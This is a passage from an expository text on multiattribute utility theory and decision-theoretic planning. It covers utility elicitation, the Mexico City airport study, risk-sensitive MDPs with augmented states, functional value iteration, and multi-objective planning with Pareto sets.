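Since $U(x_0,y_0)=0$, the utility of any combination is the utility of its pay plus the utility of its free days. With any number of attributes the *additive form* is

$$U=\sum_i k_iu_i,\qquad \sum_i k_i=1.$$

An additive utility function is more flexible than a weighted sum of the attributes themselves, because each $u_i$ can flatten as its attribute grows. Its indifference curves can therefore be curved, as they are for $\log x+\log y$.

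Now suppose only that pay and free days are utility independent of each other. For any fixed number of free days, the utility of pay keeps the same shape, so $U(x,y)=a(y)+b(y)\,u_1(x)$. At the worst pay this equals $a(y)$, which must be $k_2u_2(y)$, where $k_2$ is the utility of the most free days with the worst pay. At the best pay it equals $a(y)+b(y)$. Because free days are utility independent of pay, that sum must also be a straight-line function of $u_2$. It runs from $k_1$, the utility of the best pay with the fewest free days, up to 1, and so equals $k_1+(1-k_1)u_2(y)$. Subtracting gives $b(y)$, and

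$$U=k_1u_1+k_2u_2+(1-k_1-k_2)\,u_1u_2 .$$

For three or more attributes, Keeney gives a theorem with surprisingly light requirements. Pick one attribute. If each pair that includes it is preferentially independent of the rest, and the chosen attribute is utility independent of all the others, then $U$ has either the additive form or the *multiplicative form*

$$1+kU=\prod_i(1+k\,k_iu_i),\qquad 1+k=\prod_i(1+k\,k_i).$$

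The weights determine $k$. If they add up to 1, the function is additive. If they add up to less than 1, $k$ is positive, and if they add up to more than 1, $k$ lies between −1 and 0. The decision maker never has to trade off more than two attributes at once, or consider a gamble in which more than one attribute varies.

### An example with weights of 0.5 and 0.3

Suppose a person who wants to travel gives pay a weight of 0.5 and free days a weight of 0.3. The equation for $k$ is

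$$1+k=(1+0.5k)(1+0.3k)=1+0.8k+0.15k^2 .$$

Cancelling gives $0.2k=0.15k^2$, so $k=4/3$. The coefficient on the product is $\tfrac43\times0.5\times0.3=0.2$, and

$$U=0.5u_1+0.3u_2+0.2u_1u_2 .$$

The extra 0.2 is what the person gains from having money and time together.

| Outcome | $u_1$ | $u_2$ | $U$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best pay, most free days | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Best pay, fewest free days | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
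| Worst pay, most free days | 0 | 1 | 0.3 |
| Worst pay, fewest free days | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A coin flip between both goods and neither has an expected utility of $(1+0)/2=0.5$, while a flip between one good and the other has $(0.5+0.3)/2=0.4$, so this person prefers the first flip. No additive function can represent that preference, because it gives both flips an expected utility of $(k_1+k_2)/2$ for any weights.

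The preference reverses when one good can substitute for the other. Someone with two possible ways of getting to hospital might give them weights of 0.7 and 0.6. The coefficient on the product is then −0.3, and a coin flip between one and the other has an expected utility of 0.65, compared with 0.5 for a flip between both and neither.

Questions about sure outcomes cannot detect any of this. The traveller's function satisfies $1+\tfrac43U=(1+\tfrac23u_1)(1+\tfrac25u_2)$, and taking logarithms turns the right-hand side into a sum:

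$$v=\log\left(1+\tfrac23u_1\right)+\log\left(1+\tfrac25u_2\right).$$

This $v$ rises and falls with $U$, so it is an additive value function for the traveller. Another person could have $v$ as a utility function. As with the product and the sum of logarithms, the two people would rank all sure outcomes the same way, but the second would be indifferent between the coins.

### The interview

*The Local Geometry of Multiattribute Tradeoff Preferences* (McGeachie, 2007) describes a traditional procedure in which the analyst first asks which attributes matter. The decision maker must then set the upper and lower limits of each attribute, consider hypothetical risks, and work out which attributes are independent of which others. After that, the two of them consider the attributes' relative importance.

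*Standard gambles*, like the one that gave the banana a utility of 0.7, measure the utility of each attribute separately. Baecher, Gros and McCusker (1975), in *Balancing Apples and Oranges*, illustrate them with an even chance of \$10,000 or nothing. If a person prefers \$5,000 for certain to the gamble, and the gamble to \$3,000, the sum with a utility of 0.5 lies between the two. The analyst narrows this range until the person is indifferent between the gamble and a certain sum, for example \$4,000. The sum that the person finds as good as an even chance of \$4,000 or \$10,000 then has a utility of 0.75, and a few more gambles fill in the curve.

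The weights come from *swing weighting*. The decision maker imagines a job with every attribute at its worst level and chooses which one they would most like to raise to its best level. That swing scores 100, and the other swings are scored relative to it. Suppose the traveller gives pay 100 and free days 60. These scores fix the ratio of the weights but not their size. To fix the size, the analyst offers a gamble between the best job overall and the worst, and asks what chance of the best job would make the traveller indifferent between the gamble and a certain job with the best pay and the fewest free days. If the answer is 50 per cent, the weights are 0.5 for pay and 0.3 for free days. If the analyst skipped the gamble and made the weights add up to 1, they would be 0.625 and 0.375, and the utility function would no longer reflect the traveller's preference for all or nothing.

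The analyst can check the utility function by asking the traveller to compare sure outcomes. One question is what increase in pay, starting from the worst job, would be as good as going from the fewest free days to the most. The answer should be the increase that takes $u_1$ to 0.6, because $0.5\times0.6=0.3$. Repeating the question from other starting points traces an indifference curve. The analyst can also test a new combination. A job where $u_1$ and $u_2$ are both 0.5 has a utility of $0.25+0.15+0.05=0.45$, so the traveller should be indifferent between it and a 45 per cent chance of the best job. If the traveller says 60 per cent, then one of the answers is wrong or utility independence fails, and the analyst and traveller go back over the questions.

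Assessing a utility function takes more work as the number of attributes grows. Keeney (1975), in *Energy Policy and Value Tradeoffs*, assessed a function of eleven attributes, including deaths, radioactive waste and electricity generated. Keeney and Sicherman (1975), in *An Interactive Computer Program for Assessing and Analyzing Preferences Concerning Multiple Objectives*, describe software meant to remove some of the practical difficulties.

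### The Mexico City airport study

In 1971 Mexico's Ministry of Public Works had to recommend how to develop Mexico City's airports for the rest of the century. The city had grown up around the existing airport. Borins, who knew Raiffa at Harvard, recalls that the ministry wanted to close it and build a new one at Zumpango, 40 kilometres to the north. Keeney and Raiffa (1993) report in *Airport Development for Mexico City* that they and Richard de Neufville of MIT spent a total of 50 man-days on the problem that summer as consultants.

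Their first model compared plans that sent different kinds of flight (domestic, international, military) to different airports in the area. It covered six attributes: cost, capacity, safety, access time, noise and social disruption. The analysts measured social disruption by the number of people construction would displace. They assessed probability distributions for these attributes and a utility function for Mexico's Director of Airports.

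The independence conditions greatly reduce the work of measuring utility over six attributes. Even with only five levels per attribute, there are 15,625 combinations, and Baecher and colleagues consider it unreasonable to map indifference surfaces directly for more than about three attributes. The additive and multiplicative forms need only six single-attribute curves and six weights.

A second model dealt with how the government should proceed and included less tangible factors such as political effects, prestige and the flexibility to change course. According to Borins, Raiffa advised upgrading the existing airport before making a huge and irrevocable commitment to Zumpango. Keeney writes that the work strongly influenced the ministry's recommendation to the president, but that its effect on the final decision was unclear.

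Later events supported this advice. The government expropriated land at Zumpango in 1974, but local opposition prevented construction, and the government revoked the expropriation in 2001. Meanwhile, the old airport grew to handle nearly 40 million passengers a year. The next plan was to build a replacement at Texcoco, closer to the city, but an incoming president abandoned it partly built in 2018, according to Mexico News Daily's *Aviation analysis firm says original airport would have been better bet*. These events support counting flexibility as an attribute. They are weaker evidence for measuring utilities, since a sensible adviser might have recommended caution without doing so.

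Baecher and colleagues concluded that the problem was a political one, about how quickly to commit to opposing sites. They also noted that the analysts assessed the preferences of government decision makers, not those of the people living near the sites. The theory describes one person's preferences, and they knew of no satisfactory way to measure a utility function for a group.

### How reliable are the answers?

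A weight can be interpreted only with the range of its attribute. Suppose the plans for an airport differ by up to €10 million in cost and up to 100 homes demolished, both utilities are linear, and an official gives cost a weight of 0.6 and homes 0.4. Each €1 million is then worth 0.06 and each home 0.004, so the official would spend €1 million to save 15 homes. If the analyst drops the most expensive plans, so that costs differ by only €5 million, the same preferences require weights of about 0.43 for cost and 0.57 for homes. If the official repeats 0.6 and 0.4 because cost still feels more important, the analyst will conclude that €1 million is worth 30 homes.

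In a 1993 experiment, Rüdiger von Nitzsch and Martin Weber found that people adjust their weights too little when an attribute's range changes. Swing weighting is partly a response to this problem, since people judge a change from one stated level to another rather than importance in general. Asking people directly how they would trade euros against homes avoids weights altogether.

The measured utility curve also depends on how the analyst asks about a gamble. The analyst can name a sure amount and ask what probability would make the gamble equally attractive, or name a probability and ask for the equivalent sure amount. Both methods should produce the same curve, but John Hershey and Paul Schoemaker found systematic differences when they compared them in 1985. Asking more questions of the same kind will not remove this bias, but asking both kinds will at least reveal it, so that the decision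 maker can reconsider which answer to keep.

There is some evidence that measured utility functions can predict choices. Keeney describes a 1965 study in which Yntema and Klem asked twenty US Air Force pilots how safe it was to land with different combinations of cloud ceiling, visibility and remaining fuel. They used a more general form than the multiplicative one, with eight constants, one for each combination of the attributes' best and worst levels. Each pilot then chose between the two situations in each of forty pairs, and Yntema and Klem judged that the choices matched the pilot's utility function satisfactorily. The test was fairly easy, since the pilots were experienced and there were only three attributes.

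For his doctorate, Keeney assessed the preferences of the nurse who ordered blood for a hospital in Cambridge, Massachusetts. The attributes were the percentage of requests the blood bank could not meet and the percentage of blood that went out of date. The nurse had no scientific training, but the interviews went smoothly. Keeney came to suspect that willingness to think hard about consequences matters more than a quantitative education.

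Baecher and colleagues are less confident, asking whether the answers reflect people's true preferences or "merely their momentary whims". They mention economists' view that behaviour in markets may be better evidence than what people say in interviews. They still think utility questions are better than ordinary opinion surveys, because the questions force people to face trade-offs. They direct much of their criticism at analysts. Studies of where to build large facilities often added up scores without checking additive independence, and one system for assessing water projects combined 78 environmental attributes this way.

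Keeney defends measuring utility functions on the grounds that the alternative is worse. An organisation may spend several man-years modelling what each option would do, then hand a report to someone who combines the results in their head within a week. He suggests moving a few man-months from building the model to measuring preferences. The analyst can also vary the weights, and if the best option stays the same, their exact values are unimportant.

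### Asking only what the decision needs

An interview can be much shorter if it only has to identify the best option. Boutilier (2002), in *A POMDP Formulation of Preference Elicitation Problems*, points out that the utility of an outcome that cannot happen is irrelevant, and that even relevant information may not be worth the trouble of getting it. Choosing the questions is then itself a planning problem. (Another response is to plan first and leave the weights open.)

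Boutilier models the problem as a *partially observable MDP*, or POMDP, in which the planner cannot see the state and has to infer it from clues. The hidden state is the user's utility function, which never changes. The planner can ask a question $q$, at a cost $c(q)$, or stop and take a decision $d$. Its belief $P$ is a probability distribution over possible utility functions, and each answer $r$ updates this to $P_r$ by Bayes' rule. Answers can be wrong, with known error rates. The best value obtainable from a belief satisfies a Bellman equation,

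$$V(P)=\max\Big\{\max_d EU(d,P),\ \max_q\Big[-c(q)+\gamma\sum_r\Pr(r\mid q,P)\,V(P_r)\Big]\Big\},$$

where $EU(d,P)$ is the expected utility of a decision.

In earlier work, Chajewska, Koller and Parr chose the single question with the highest expected value of information. A small example shows how this can fail. Option A has a known utility of 0.75. Option B leads to one of two outcomes with equal probability, and the user's utility for each outcome is independently 0.9 or 0.2, also with equal probability. B is worth 0.55 on average, so A looks better. Learning that one of these utilities is 0.9 raises B to only 0.725, so no single question can change the decision, and a planner using the one-step method asks none. Learning that both are 0.9 raises B to 0.9. This happens a quarter of the time, for an average gain of 0.0375. If each question reduces utility by 0.01 and the planner asks the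 second only when the first answer is favourable, the average reduction is 0.015, so asking is worthwhile.

The general problem is hard because there are infinitely many possible utility functions and infinitely many gambles to ask about. Boutilier represents the belief as a mixture of simple distributions and approximates the value of each type of question. He treats the value of a question under a mixture as the weighted average of its values under the components. Despite the proof he offers, this can overestimate the value of asking, because it assumes that the planner will know which component is true when it decides. In the example above, with no discounting, averaging over the two possible utilities of the second outcome gives the first question a value of 0.7775, but the correct value is 0.7725.

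McGeachie shortens the interview differently, by letting users state whichever preferences they find easy to express. Someone shopping for a laptop might say that they prefer a \$1,500 machine at 3 GHz to a \$2,000 one at 3.4 GHz, and that weight matters more than price. McGeachie treats such statements as limits on the slopes of the utility function. "Colour is five times as important as price" means that utility rises five times as fast in the direction of better colour as in that of better price, which generalizes the marginal rate of substitution. A program then builds a utility function that fits however many statements the user has made.

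"Five times as important" still depends on the units in which the program measures colour and price, which is another form of the problem with ranges. A statement such as "an hour less travel is worth \$50" does not have this problem. Neither kind of statement describes preferences over gambles, so someone choosing under risk will still need to answer a few questions about them.

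## The view that a plan should be scored by the utility of its whole outcome

An interview about jobs or airports yields a utility function for final results, such as a level of pay and a number of free days. In a Markov decision process, rewards arrive one step at a time, so the planner must decide what to apply the function to. Koenig and Simmons (1993) argue in *Utility-Based Planning* that a person who will carry out a plan only once or a few times should apply the function to the totals at the end of the run.

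Liu and Koenig (2008), in *An Exact Algorithm for Solving MDPs under Risk-Sensitive Planning Objectives*, illustrate the point with a quiz show. A contestant can leave with \$500,000 or guess between two answers, winning \$1,000,000 if right and keeping \$32,000 if wrong. Guessing yields \$516,000 on average, but many contestants leave because they will play only once, so no later win can make up for a loss. Others have reason to seek risk. If a team cares only about winning a race and its robot is slightly slower than its rivals, it should prefer a plan with more variable times, even if that plan is slower on average. Koenig, Muise and Sanner, in *Non-Traditional Objective Functions for MDPs*, note that several uses of planning programs, such as responding to oil spills or running spacecraft, typically involve high-stakes decisions made only once.

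Repeating a choice makes its average result a good guide only if good results can offset bad ones. Koenig and Simmons imagine someone who chooses a lottery each month to supply that month's food. The food spoils within thirty days, so a surplus in May cannot make up for a shortage in June. The outcome that matters is therefore a single month's supply, however many months there are.

In *Utility Models for Goal-Directed, Decision-Theoretic Planners*, Haddawy and Hanks (1998) found that 55 of 67 papers on planning algorithms at three conferences in the 1990s treated all plans that reached the goal as equally good. Maximising the chance of reaching a goal agrees with maximising expected utility only when utility has two levels, one for success and one for failure. Two levels can't represent the preferences of someone who would rather be five minutes late than an hour late, or who would still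 want two library books if the third were out on loan. Haddawy and Hanks therefore assign a utility to each *chronicle*, a complete account of one way the plan might turn out.

### Why the utility of each step is not enough

Replacing each reward with its utility and leaving the planning method unchanged usually doesn't work, because the utility of a sum generally differs from the sum of the utilities. If utility is the square root of money, one payment of €100 has a utility of 10, but four payments of €25 have utilities that add up to 20. A planner using this method would therefore accept less money in total if it came in smaller payments. Koenig and Simmons suspect that researchers neglected attitudes to risk because they assumed the method would work.

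The problem is clearer when there is a deadline. Suppose a traveller has 14 minutes to reach a meeting. The first part of the journey takes either 2 or 8 minutes, with equal probability. The traveller then chooses between route A, which always takes 10 minutes, and route B, which takes 4 minutes with probability 0.8 and 20 minutes with probability 0.2. Utility is 1 for arriving on time and 0 for arriving late.

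The shortcut applies the 14-minute limit to each part of the journey separately. The first part always scores 1, route A scores 1 and route B scores 0.8 on average, so the planner always takes A. The traveller then arrives on time only if the first part was quick, which happens half the time. Minimising the average journey time works better, because the planner then takes B, which has the lower mean (7.2 minutes) and gets the traveller there on time in 80 per cent of cases.

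### How the past re-enters

The traveller can do better than either by checking the time. Route A is certain to arrive on time with 12 minutes left and certain to be late with 6, while B has an 80 per cent chance of arriving on time in both cases. Taking A after a quick start and B after a slow one raises the overall chance to 90 per cent. The right choice at the same junction therefore depends on the minutes already used.

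In the three-action example, a prior holding of (2,0) moved the best choice from (4,4) to (1,9) in the same way.

A smooth utility function can have this effect without any deadline. In an example from Koenig and Simmons, the utility of a total cost $c$ is $-\sqrt{c}$, and the choice is between a certain cost of 0.48 and a gamble that costs 0.10 or 1.00 with equal probability. After spending 0.10, the decision maker should gamble, because the expected utility is −0.748, against −0.762 for the certain cost. After spending 1.00, the decision maker should take the certain cost, which has a utility of −1.217, against −1.232 for the gamble. Under this utility function, the decision maker is risk-seeking, but less so as costs accumulate.

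The traveller counts the minutes already used because they are part of the arrival time, and is free to choose either route. This differs from the sunk-cost fallacy, in which someone sticks with a failing plan because of what they have already spent on it.

### Enlarging the state

The standard solution is to use an *augmented state*, which combines the ordinary state $s$ with the running total $x$. Let $F$ be the utility function for the final total. The planner then proceeds as follows.

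1. Start in the state $(s_0,0)$.
2. When action $a$ leads from $s$ to $s'$ and brings a reward $r$, move from $(s,x)$ to $(s',x+r)$. The probability is still $T(s,a,s')$.
3. In place of $r$, count the change in utility, $F(x+r)-F(x)$.
4. Solve the result as an ordinary MDP.

As with the reward that depends on the whole history, the intermediate terms cancel:

$$[F(r_1)-F(0)]+[F(r_1+r_2)-F(r_1)]+\dots=F(\text{final total})-F(0).$$

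Maximising the expected sum therefore maximises expected utility, and the Markov assumption holds again because the state includes the total.

For the traveller, $x$ is the number of minutes used, and $F(x)$ is 1 up to 14 minutes and 0 after that. The first part of the journey never uses up the 14 minutes, so its reward is 0.

| Minutes used at the junction | Route | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|
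| 2 | A | $F(12)-F(2)=0$ |
| 2 | B | $0.8\times0+0.2\times(-1)=-0.2$ |
| 8 | A | $F(18)-F(8)=-1$ |
| 8 | B | $0.8\times0+0.2\times(-1)=-0.2$ |

The best choices are worth 0 after 2 minutes and −0.2 after 8, so the value at the start is −0.1. Adding $F(0)=1$ gives the 90 per cent chance of arriving on time.

According to *Multivariate Utility Optimization* (Laschos, Seidel and Obermayer, 2019), Nicole Bäuerle and Ulrich Rieder proved in 2014 that the planner needs no other information about the past when rewards are undiscounted. With discounting, the state must also include the discount accumulated so far, because it determines how much the next reward adds to the total. The changes in utility are then added without further discounting, because further discounting would prevent them from cancelling.

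Laschos and colleagues extend the method to several attributes by keeping a separate total for each. One of their examples is a government that divides tax money between education, infrastructure and health. $F$ can then be any multi-attribute utility function that rises with each total, including the additive and multiplicative forms. The drawback is a larger set of states, since each combination of totals that the process can reach counts as a separate state.

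### Exponential utility

There is one family of curved utility functions for which the planner can ignore the total. Suppose a cautious traveller's loss from a journey of $t$ minutes is $b^t$, where $b$ is greater than 1, and utility is minus the loss. After $x$ minutes, a route that takes $y$ more minutes leads to a loss of

$$b^{x+y}=b^x\,b^y .$$

The $x$ minutes already used multiply the loss from every route by the same positive number, $b^x$, so they cannot change the ranking. With $b=1.15$, route A has a loss of 4.05 and route B an expected loss of 4.67. After 8 minutes, both losses are about 3.06 times as large, and A is still better.

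The planner can therefore use the original states. If an action costs $c$, the smallest expected loss from state $s$ satisfies

$$L(s)=\min_a\sum_{s'}T(s,a,s')\,b^{\,c(s,a,s')}\,L(s'),\qquad L(\text{goal})=1,$$

provided the losses are finite. This resembles the Bellman equation, except that the cost of a step multiplies what follows instead of adding to it. In Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh's terms, preferences of this kind are memoryless but not additive.

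Ronald Howard and James Matheson developed the theory in 1972. It is based on the *delta property*, which means that if every prize in a gamble rises by €100, the certain sum the person finds equally good also rises by €100. Up to the choice of zero and unit, only linear and exponential utility functions have this property.

Koenig and Simmons show that a risk-seeking version can be converted into the problem of maximising the chance of reaching a goal. Suppose utility is $2^{-t}$, so that each extra minute halves it. A machine that breaks down with probability one half every minute also has a $2^{-t}$ chance of still running after $t$ minutes, so the plan with the highest expected utility is the one most likely to reach the goal before a breakdown. In their example, a gripper takes a minute to try to move a block and succeeds with probability 0.1. Otherwise it drops the block on the table.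 The transformation halves these probabilities to 0.05 and 0.45 and assigns the remaining 0.5 to a dead end. A program that maximises the chance of reaching a goal can then take time into account without any change to its method.

Koenig and Simmons test this on a task that a planner can complete either by painting blocks, which takes exactly six minutes, or by attempting unreliable moves. A sufficiently risk-seeking decision maker chooses a plan that takes 19.3 minutes on average, because it might take only three. Such a person may also prefer a plan that can fail altogether. If finishing in $t$ minutes has utility $2^{-t}$, an even chance of finishing in one minute or never finishing is worth 0.25, while a certain finish in three minutes is worth 0.125. They see nothing wrong with this preference from the standpoint of utility theory, and it may be right for the team that only wants to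 win a race.

The restriction to exponentials is serious, however, because no value of $b$ makes the traveller switch routes as the deadline approaches. With $b=1.15$ the traveller always takes route A, and with $b=1.1$ always route B. Koenig and colleagues add that risk-averse people typically become less cautious as they grow richer, which an exponential function cannot represent either.

### Functional value iteration

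For other utility functions, the planner can keep the total in the state but avoid storing a separate value for every possible total. *Functional value iteration*, which Liu and Koenig, in *Risk-Sensitive Planning with One-Switch Utility Functions*, introduced, stores a whole function for each ordinary state. The function gives the best expected utility from that state for every level of wealth $w$, meaning initial wealth plus the rewards received so far:

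$$V(s,w)=\max_a\sum_{s'}T(s,a,s')\,V(s',\,w+r),\qquad V(\text{goal},w)=U(w).$$

The deadline example shows how compact this can be. Let $m$ be the number of minutes left at the junction. Route A has a value of 0 below 10 minutes and 1 from then on. Route B has a value of 0 below 4 minutes, 0.8 from 4 to 20, and 1 from 20 on. Taking the higher value at each point gives

$$J(m)=\begin{cases}0 & m<4\\ 0.8 & 4\le m<10\\ 1 & m\ge 10.\end{cases}$$

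Three flat pieces cover every possible amount of time. The first part of the journey takes 2 or 8 minutes, so the value at the start is $\tfrac12J(m-2)+\tfrac12J(m-8)$. This one calculation gives the value for every deadline. The resulting function has four pieces and equals 0.9 for any deadline from 12 minutes up to 18.

*Functional Value Iteration for Decision-Theoretic Planning with General Utility Functions* (Liu and Koenig, 2006) extends the method to piecewise linear utility functions. The method only needs to shift functions, average them and take their maximum. Each of these operations turns piecewise linear functions into another piecewise linear function, although the number of pieces typically grows as the calculation goes on.

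Piecewise linear functions can also approximate other utility functions. If the approximation is never off by more than $\varepsilon$, then no policy's expected utility is off by more than $\varepsilon$, and the policy that is best under the approximation falls short of the optimal policy by at most $2\varepsilon$. Koenig and colleagues point out that the planner can bound the error by approximating from above and below. It can then accept a larger error to make the calculation faster.

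Another option is a *one-switch* utility function, which has the form

$$U(w)=w-D\gamma^{w},\qquad D>0,\quad 0<\gamma<1 .$$

The exponential part makes a poor person cautious, but it fades as wealth grows, so a rich person comes close to maximising expected money. As wealth rises, the choice that a person with this utility function makes between any two options changes at most once. With $D=1{,}000{,}000$ and $\gamma=0.999999$, the quiz contestant should leave if their wealth is below about \$1.35 million and guess if it is above.

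Liu and Koenig also describe a homeowner with termites. Treating the house oneself costs \$100 and works a quarter of the time. A professional charges \$1,000 and succeeds 95 per cent of the time. Moving to a termite-free house costs \$10,000. Repeating the home treatment until it works costs \$400 on average, so a planner who minimises expected cost would choose that.

Now suppose the homeowner has no wealth and a one-switch utility function with $D=10^{-9}$ and $\gamma=0.997$. A long run of failures matters a great deal, even though it is unlikely. Each home treatment fails with probability 0.75, and each failure multiplies the exponential part of the loss by about 1.35. The product of these two numbers is just over 1, so the expected loss is infinite if the treatment can be repeated without limit. Repeatedly hiring the professional also has an infinite expected loss.

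| Policy | Expected utility |
|---|---|
| Repeat the home treatment until it works | −∞ |
| Repeat the professional treatment until it works | −∞ |
| Move at once | −21,179 |
| Try the home treatment twice, then move | about −17,270 |
| Hire the professional once, then move | about −12,780 |

The first three policies ignore what the homeowner has already spent, while the last two set a limit and do better. (Liu and Koenig give −17,193 for two home treatments because they round the probabilities.)

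Liu and Koenig's 2008 method finds the best values for this kind of utility exactly, whereas functional value iteration typically only approaches them. When debt is large enough, the exponential part of the utility dominates and a single policy that ignores wealth is optimal, so the method starts at those wealth levels and works upwards. Every action costs money, so it leads to a lower wealth level whose values the method has already calculated.

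### Goals, deadlines and resources

A utility function over chronicles can describe almost any preference, but it may do little to guide a planning program's search for a good plan. A goal gives more guidance. If the goal is to have a parcel at the depot, the program can look for actions that put parcels at depots and then work backwards. Haddawy and Hanks try to keep this advantage by giving each goal its own utility function, adding another for resources such as fuel and wear on equipment, and combining them in the additive or multiplicative form.

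Each goal specifies what to achieve and when. In one example, a farmer can deliver up to ten tons of tomatoes an hour between 8 a.m. and midnight. The weight on each hour's delivery is constant until noon and falls steadily through the afternoon and evening, so late deliveries still have some value. The combined form requires the goals to be utility independent, so having a truck fuelled and having it loaded count as one goal if neither is useful without the other.

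Williamson and Hanks (1994), in *Utility-Directed Planning*, describe a program called PYRRHUS, which uses this structure to discard plans before completing them. Suppose a delivery has a weight of 0.7, fuel economy has a weight of 0.3, and the weighted utilities are added. If the first few steps of a plan use so much fuel that its fuel utility can be at most 0.2, the whole plan can score at most $0.7+0.3\times0.2=0.76$. If the program has already found a complete plan that scores 0.8, it can drop the unfinished one. Williamson and Hanks found that, with some utility models, this made finding the best plan easier than finding any plan that reached the goal, but with others it was harder.

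A goal may also be impossible to guarantee. Freire and Delgado (2017), in *GUBS*, imagine a person who wants to cross a river above a waterfall. Walking to a distant bridge is safe but slow, and swimming is faster but risky. A rule that puts the chance of success first and considers cost only to break ties always selects the bridge, however far away it is. They propose instead to score a run by

$$U=u(C)+K\,[\text{goal reached}],$$

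where $C$ is the total cost, $u$ falls as the cost rises, and the run earns the bonus $K$ only if it reaches the goal. If $u$ lies between two fixed limits and $K$ is larger than the gap between them, every successful run scores higher than every failed one.

The person may still accept some risk. Suppose the bridge takes 201 steps, while swimming takes 20 and succeeds with probability 0.9. Let $u(C)=e^{-0.01C}$, and let a failed run score zero. With $K=1$, the bridge scores 1.13 and swimming averages 1.64. With $K=10$, the bridge scores 10.13 and swimming averages 9.74. The bridge becomes the better plan when $K$ exceeds about 6, so choosing $K$ means deciding how much extra walking to accept for a given reduction in risk.

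Freire and Delgado also give a general limit on this trade-off. If the values of $u$ range from 0 to 1, a policy that succeeds with probability $P'$ can beat one with a higher probability $P$ only if $P'/P$ is greater than $K/(K+1)$. When $K=1$, for example, a policy must have a probability of success of more than 1/2 to beat one that is certain to succeed.

To find the best policy, the planner includes the accumulated cost in the state and scores each step by the change in $u$, as in the general construction. When costs are positive whole numbers, the total can only rise, so the planner can start at the largest total under consideration and calculate the values in a single pass down to zero.

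### Learning from recorded runs

All these methods require known transition probabilities. Kim and colleagues developed AETDICE for cases where the planner has only a fixed set of recorded runs and cannot collect more. The program first extends each recorded state to include the reward totals so far. It then replaces each reward vector with the change in utility, except at the first step, which receives the full utility of its reward. Some earlier methods counted utility only at the end of a run. Spreading it over the steps gives the same sum but provides earlier feedback for learning.

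For whole-outcome utility, the recordings now describe an ordinary single-reward problem, and standard methods for learning from recorded data apply. AETDICE also covers objectives of the form

$$G\big(\mathbb{E}[F(\mathbf{R})]\big),$$

where $\mathbf{R}$ is the vector of totals for a run, $F$ turns it into one or more utilities, and $G$ combines their averages. A linear $G$ gives whole-outcome utility. If $F$ leaves the totals unchanged and $G$ is curved, the result is average-outcome utility, and curving both gives a mixture of the two.

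A curved $G$ prevents the program from judging each action separately, because the value of improving one average depends on the others. AETDICE therefore optimises how often the policy should visit each augmented state and take each action there. Write $p_t(z,a)$ for the probability of being in augmented state $z$ and taking action $a$ at step $t$, $q_t(z,a)$ for the share of recordings in which this happens, and $\boldsymbol{\Delta}(z,a)$ for the resulting change in utility. The objective is

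$$G\Big(\sum_t\sum_z\sum_a p_t(z,a)\,\boldsymbol{\Delta}(z,a)\Big)-\beta\sum_t D(p_t,q_t).$$

The sum inside $G$ is the vector of expected utilities. The last term penalises the policy for departing from the recorded behaviour; $D$ measures the difference and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. The probabilities must also be consistent with one another, since a policy cannot visit a state more often than its earlier actions lead there. If $G$ is concave (bending downwards), this is a convex optimisation problem whatever the shape of $F$, so every local maximum is also a global maximum.

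The solution assigns each recorded step a weight equal to how often the best policy would take it divided by how often it occurs in the data. A weight of 3 means the best policy would take the step three times as often as it occurs in the data, and a weight of zero means the best policy would never take it. The program then learns a policy by imitating the recorded actions in proportion to their weights.

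The recordings need to cover the totals as well as the ordinary states and actions. Recordings of a taxi at a corner early in its shift may not show what to do there after three deliveries to the same group of passengers. AETDICE's penalty keeps the policy to combinations that appear in the data, so gaps limit how good the policy can be. Relabelling the recordings with other totals can fill some of the gaps, since the total so far does not affect where an action leads.

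## The view that the trade-offs should be computed first and chosen later

Most of the planners described so far need a utility function, or at least a set of weights, before they start. Diederik Roijers, Shimon Whiteson, Peter Vamplew, Conor Hayes and others argue that the planner should often first work out which combinations of, say, cost, delay and safety are achievable, and that people should then choose among them.

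### Three reasons to wait

Roijers and colleagues describe three situations in which fixing the trade-offs first causes problems. In the first, the weights are not yet known. For example, a transport operator wants to reduce both delay and pollution, and must buy pollution credits whose price changes daily. Replanning the whole network each morning may take too long. The operator can instead compute in advance a set of plans that contains a best plan for every possible price.

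In the second case, nobody can state the weights. For example, a new railway line would shorten journeys but spoil a view, and council members may disagree about how much the view matters. Roijers and colleagues argue that people find it easier to choose between actual plans than to weigh hypothetical trade-offs.

In the third case, the utility function is known but is not a weighted sum. Converting it into a single additive reward may require so many extra states that the problem becomes intractable. The planner returns only one policy, so nobody has to choose among several.

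Hayes and colleagues add cases in which preferences change or become clearer over time. For example, a city might treat pollution as one attribute, then see on a map of the results that levels are high around a school. It can then split pollution into two attributes and plan again.

Proponents of this view object that engineers end up guessing other people's weights, and that an engineer who adjusts the weights until the behaviour seems acceptable may stop long before finding the best plan. A single reward also makes the result hard to explain. If a robot breaks a vase, a planner with one reward can show only that swerving would have scored 3.451 less. A planner that keeps the attributes separate can show that swerving would have saved the vase but raised the chance of hitting the dog by half a percentage point. The owner can then dispute either the estimate or the priority.

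Their practical evidence is modest. One research team used a single reward to control a clutch and got acceptable results. A second team tried several utility functions and got better results. This shows that the first team's weights were not the best, but a patient designer could also have tried several single rewards.

Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *Scalar reward is not enough*, argue that an agent with separate rewards can learn about goals it does not have yet, so it can adapt quickly when its goals change. Their paper responds to David Silver, Satinder Singh, Doina Precup and Richard Sutton, who had defended the single reward as the general case. Vamplew and colleagues reply that a single reward is a special case, a reward vector with one entry.

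Whiteson and Roijers (2016), in *Multi-Objective Planning under Uncertainty*, conclude that "the burden of proof rests with the a priori scalarization", meaning that whoever combines the attributes before planning must justify doing so. They concede that having several objectives does not by itself establish this, since a designer could add them up. They also accept that someone who knows the weights and wants a weighted sum needs no special methods. Combining the attributes first is therefore much easier to justify for a firm that sells bottles and cans at known prices than for a council that cannot agree on how much a scenic view is worth.

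### The Pareto set and the convex coverage set

A planner can discard some policies even without the utility function. One return vector *dominates* another if it is at least as good in every attribute and better in at least one. The *Pareto set* contains the achievable return vectors that no other achievable vector dominates. A *convex coverage set* is smaller, with at least one best policy for every choice of weights and only policies that are best for some choice.

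Barrett and Narayanan (2008), in *Learning All Optimal Policies with Multiple Criteria*, illustrate the difference with guinea pigs in a maze. Each animal can visit one of four places.

| Place | Hay | Carrot | Best when the weight on hay is |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | above 0.6 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | below 0.4 |
| 3 | 0.6 | 0.6 | from 0.4 to 0.6 |
| 4 | 0.7 | 0.4 | never |

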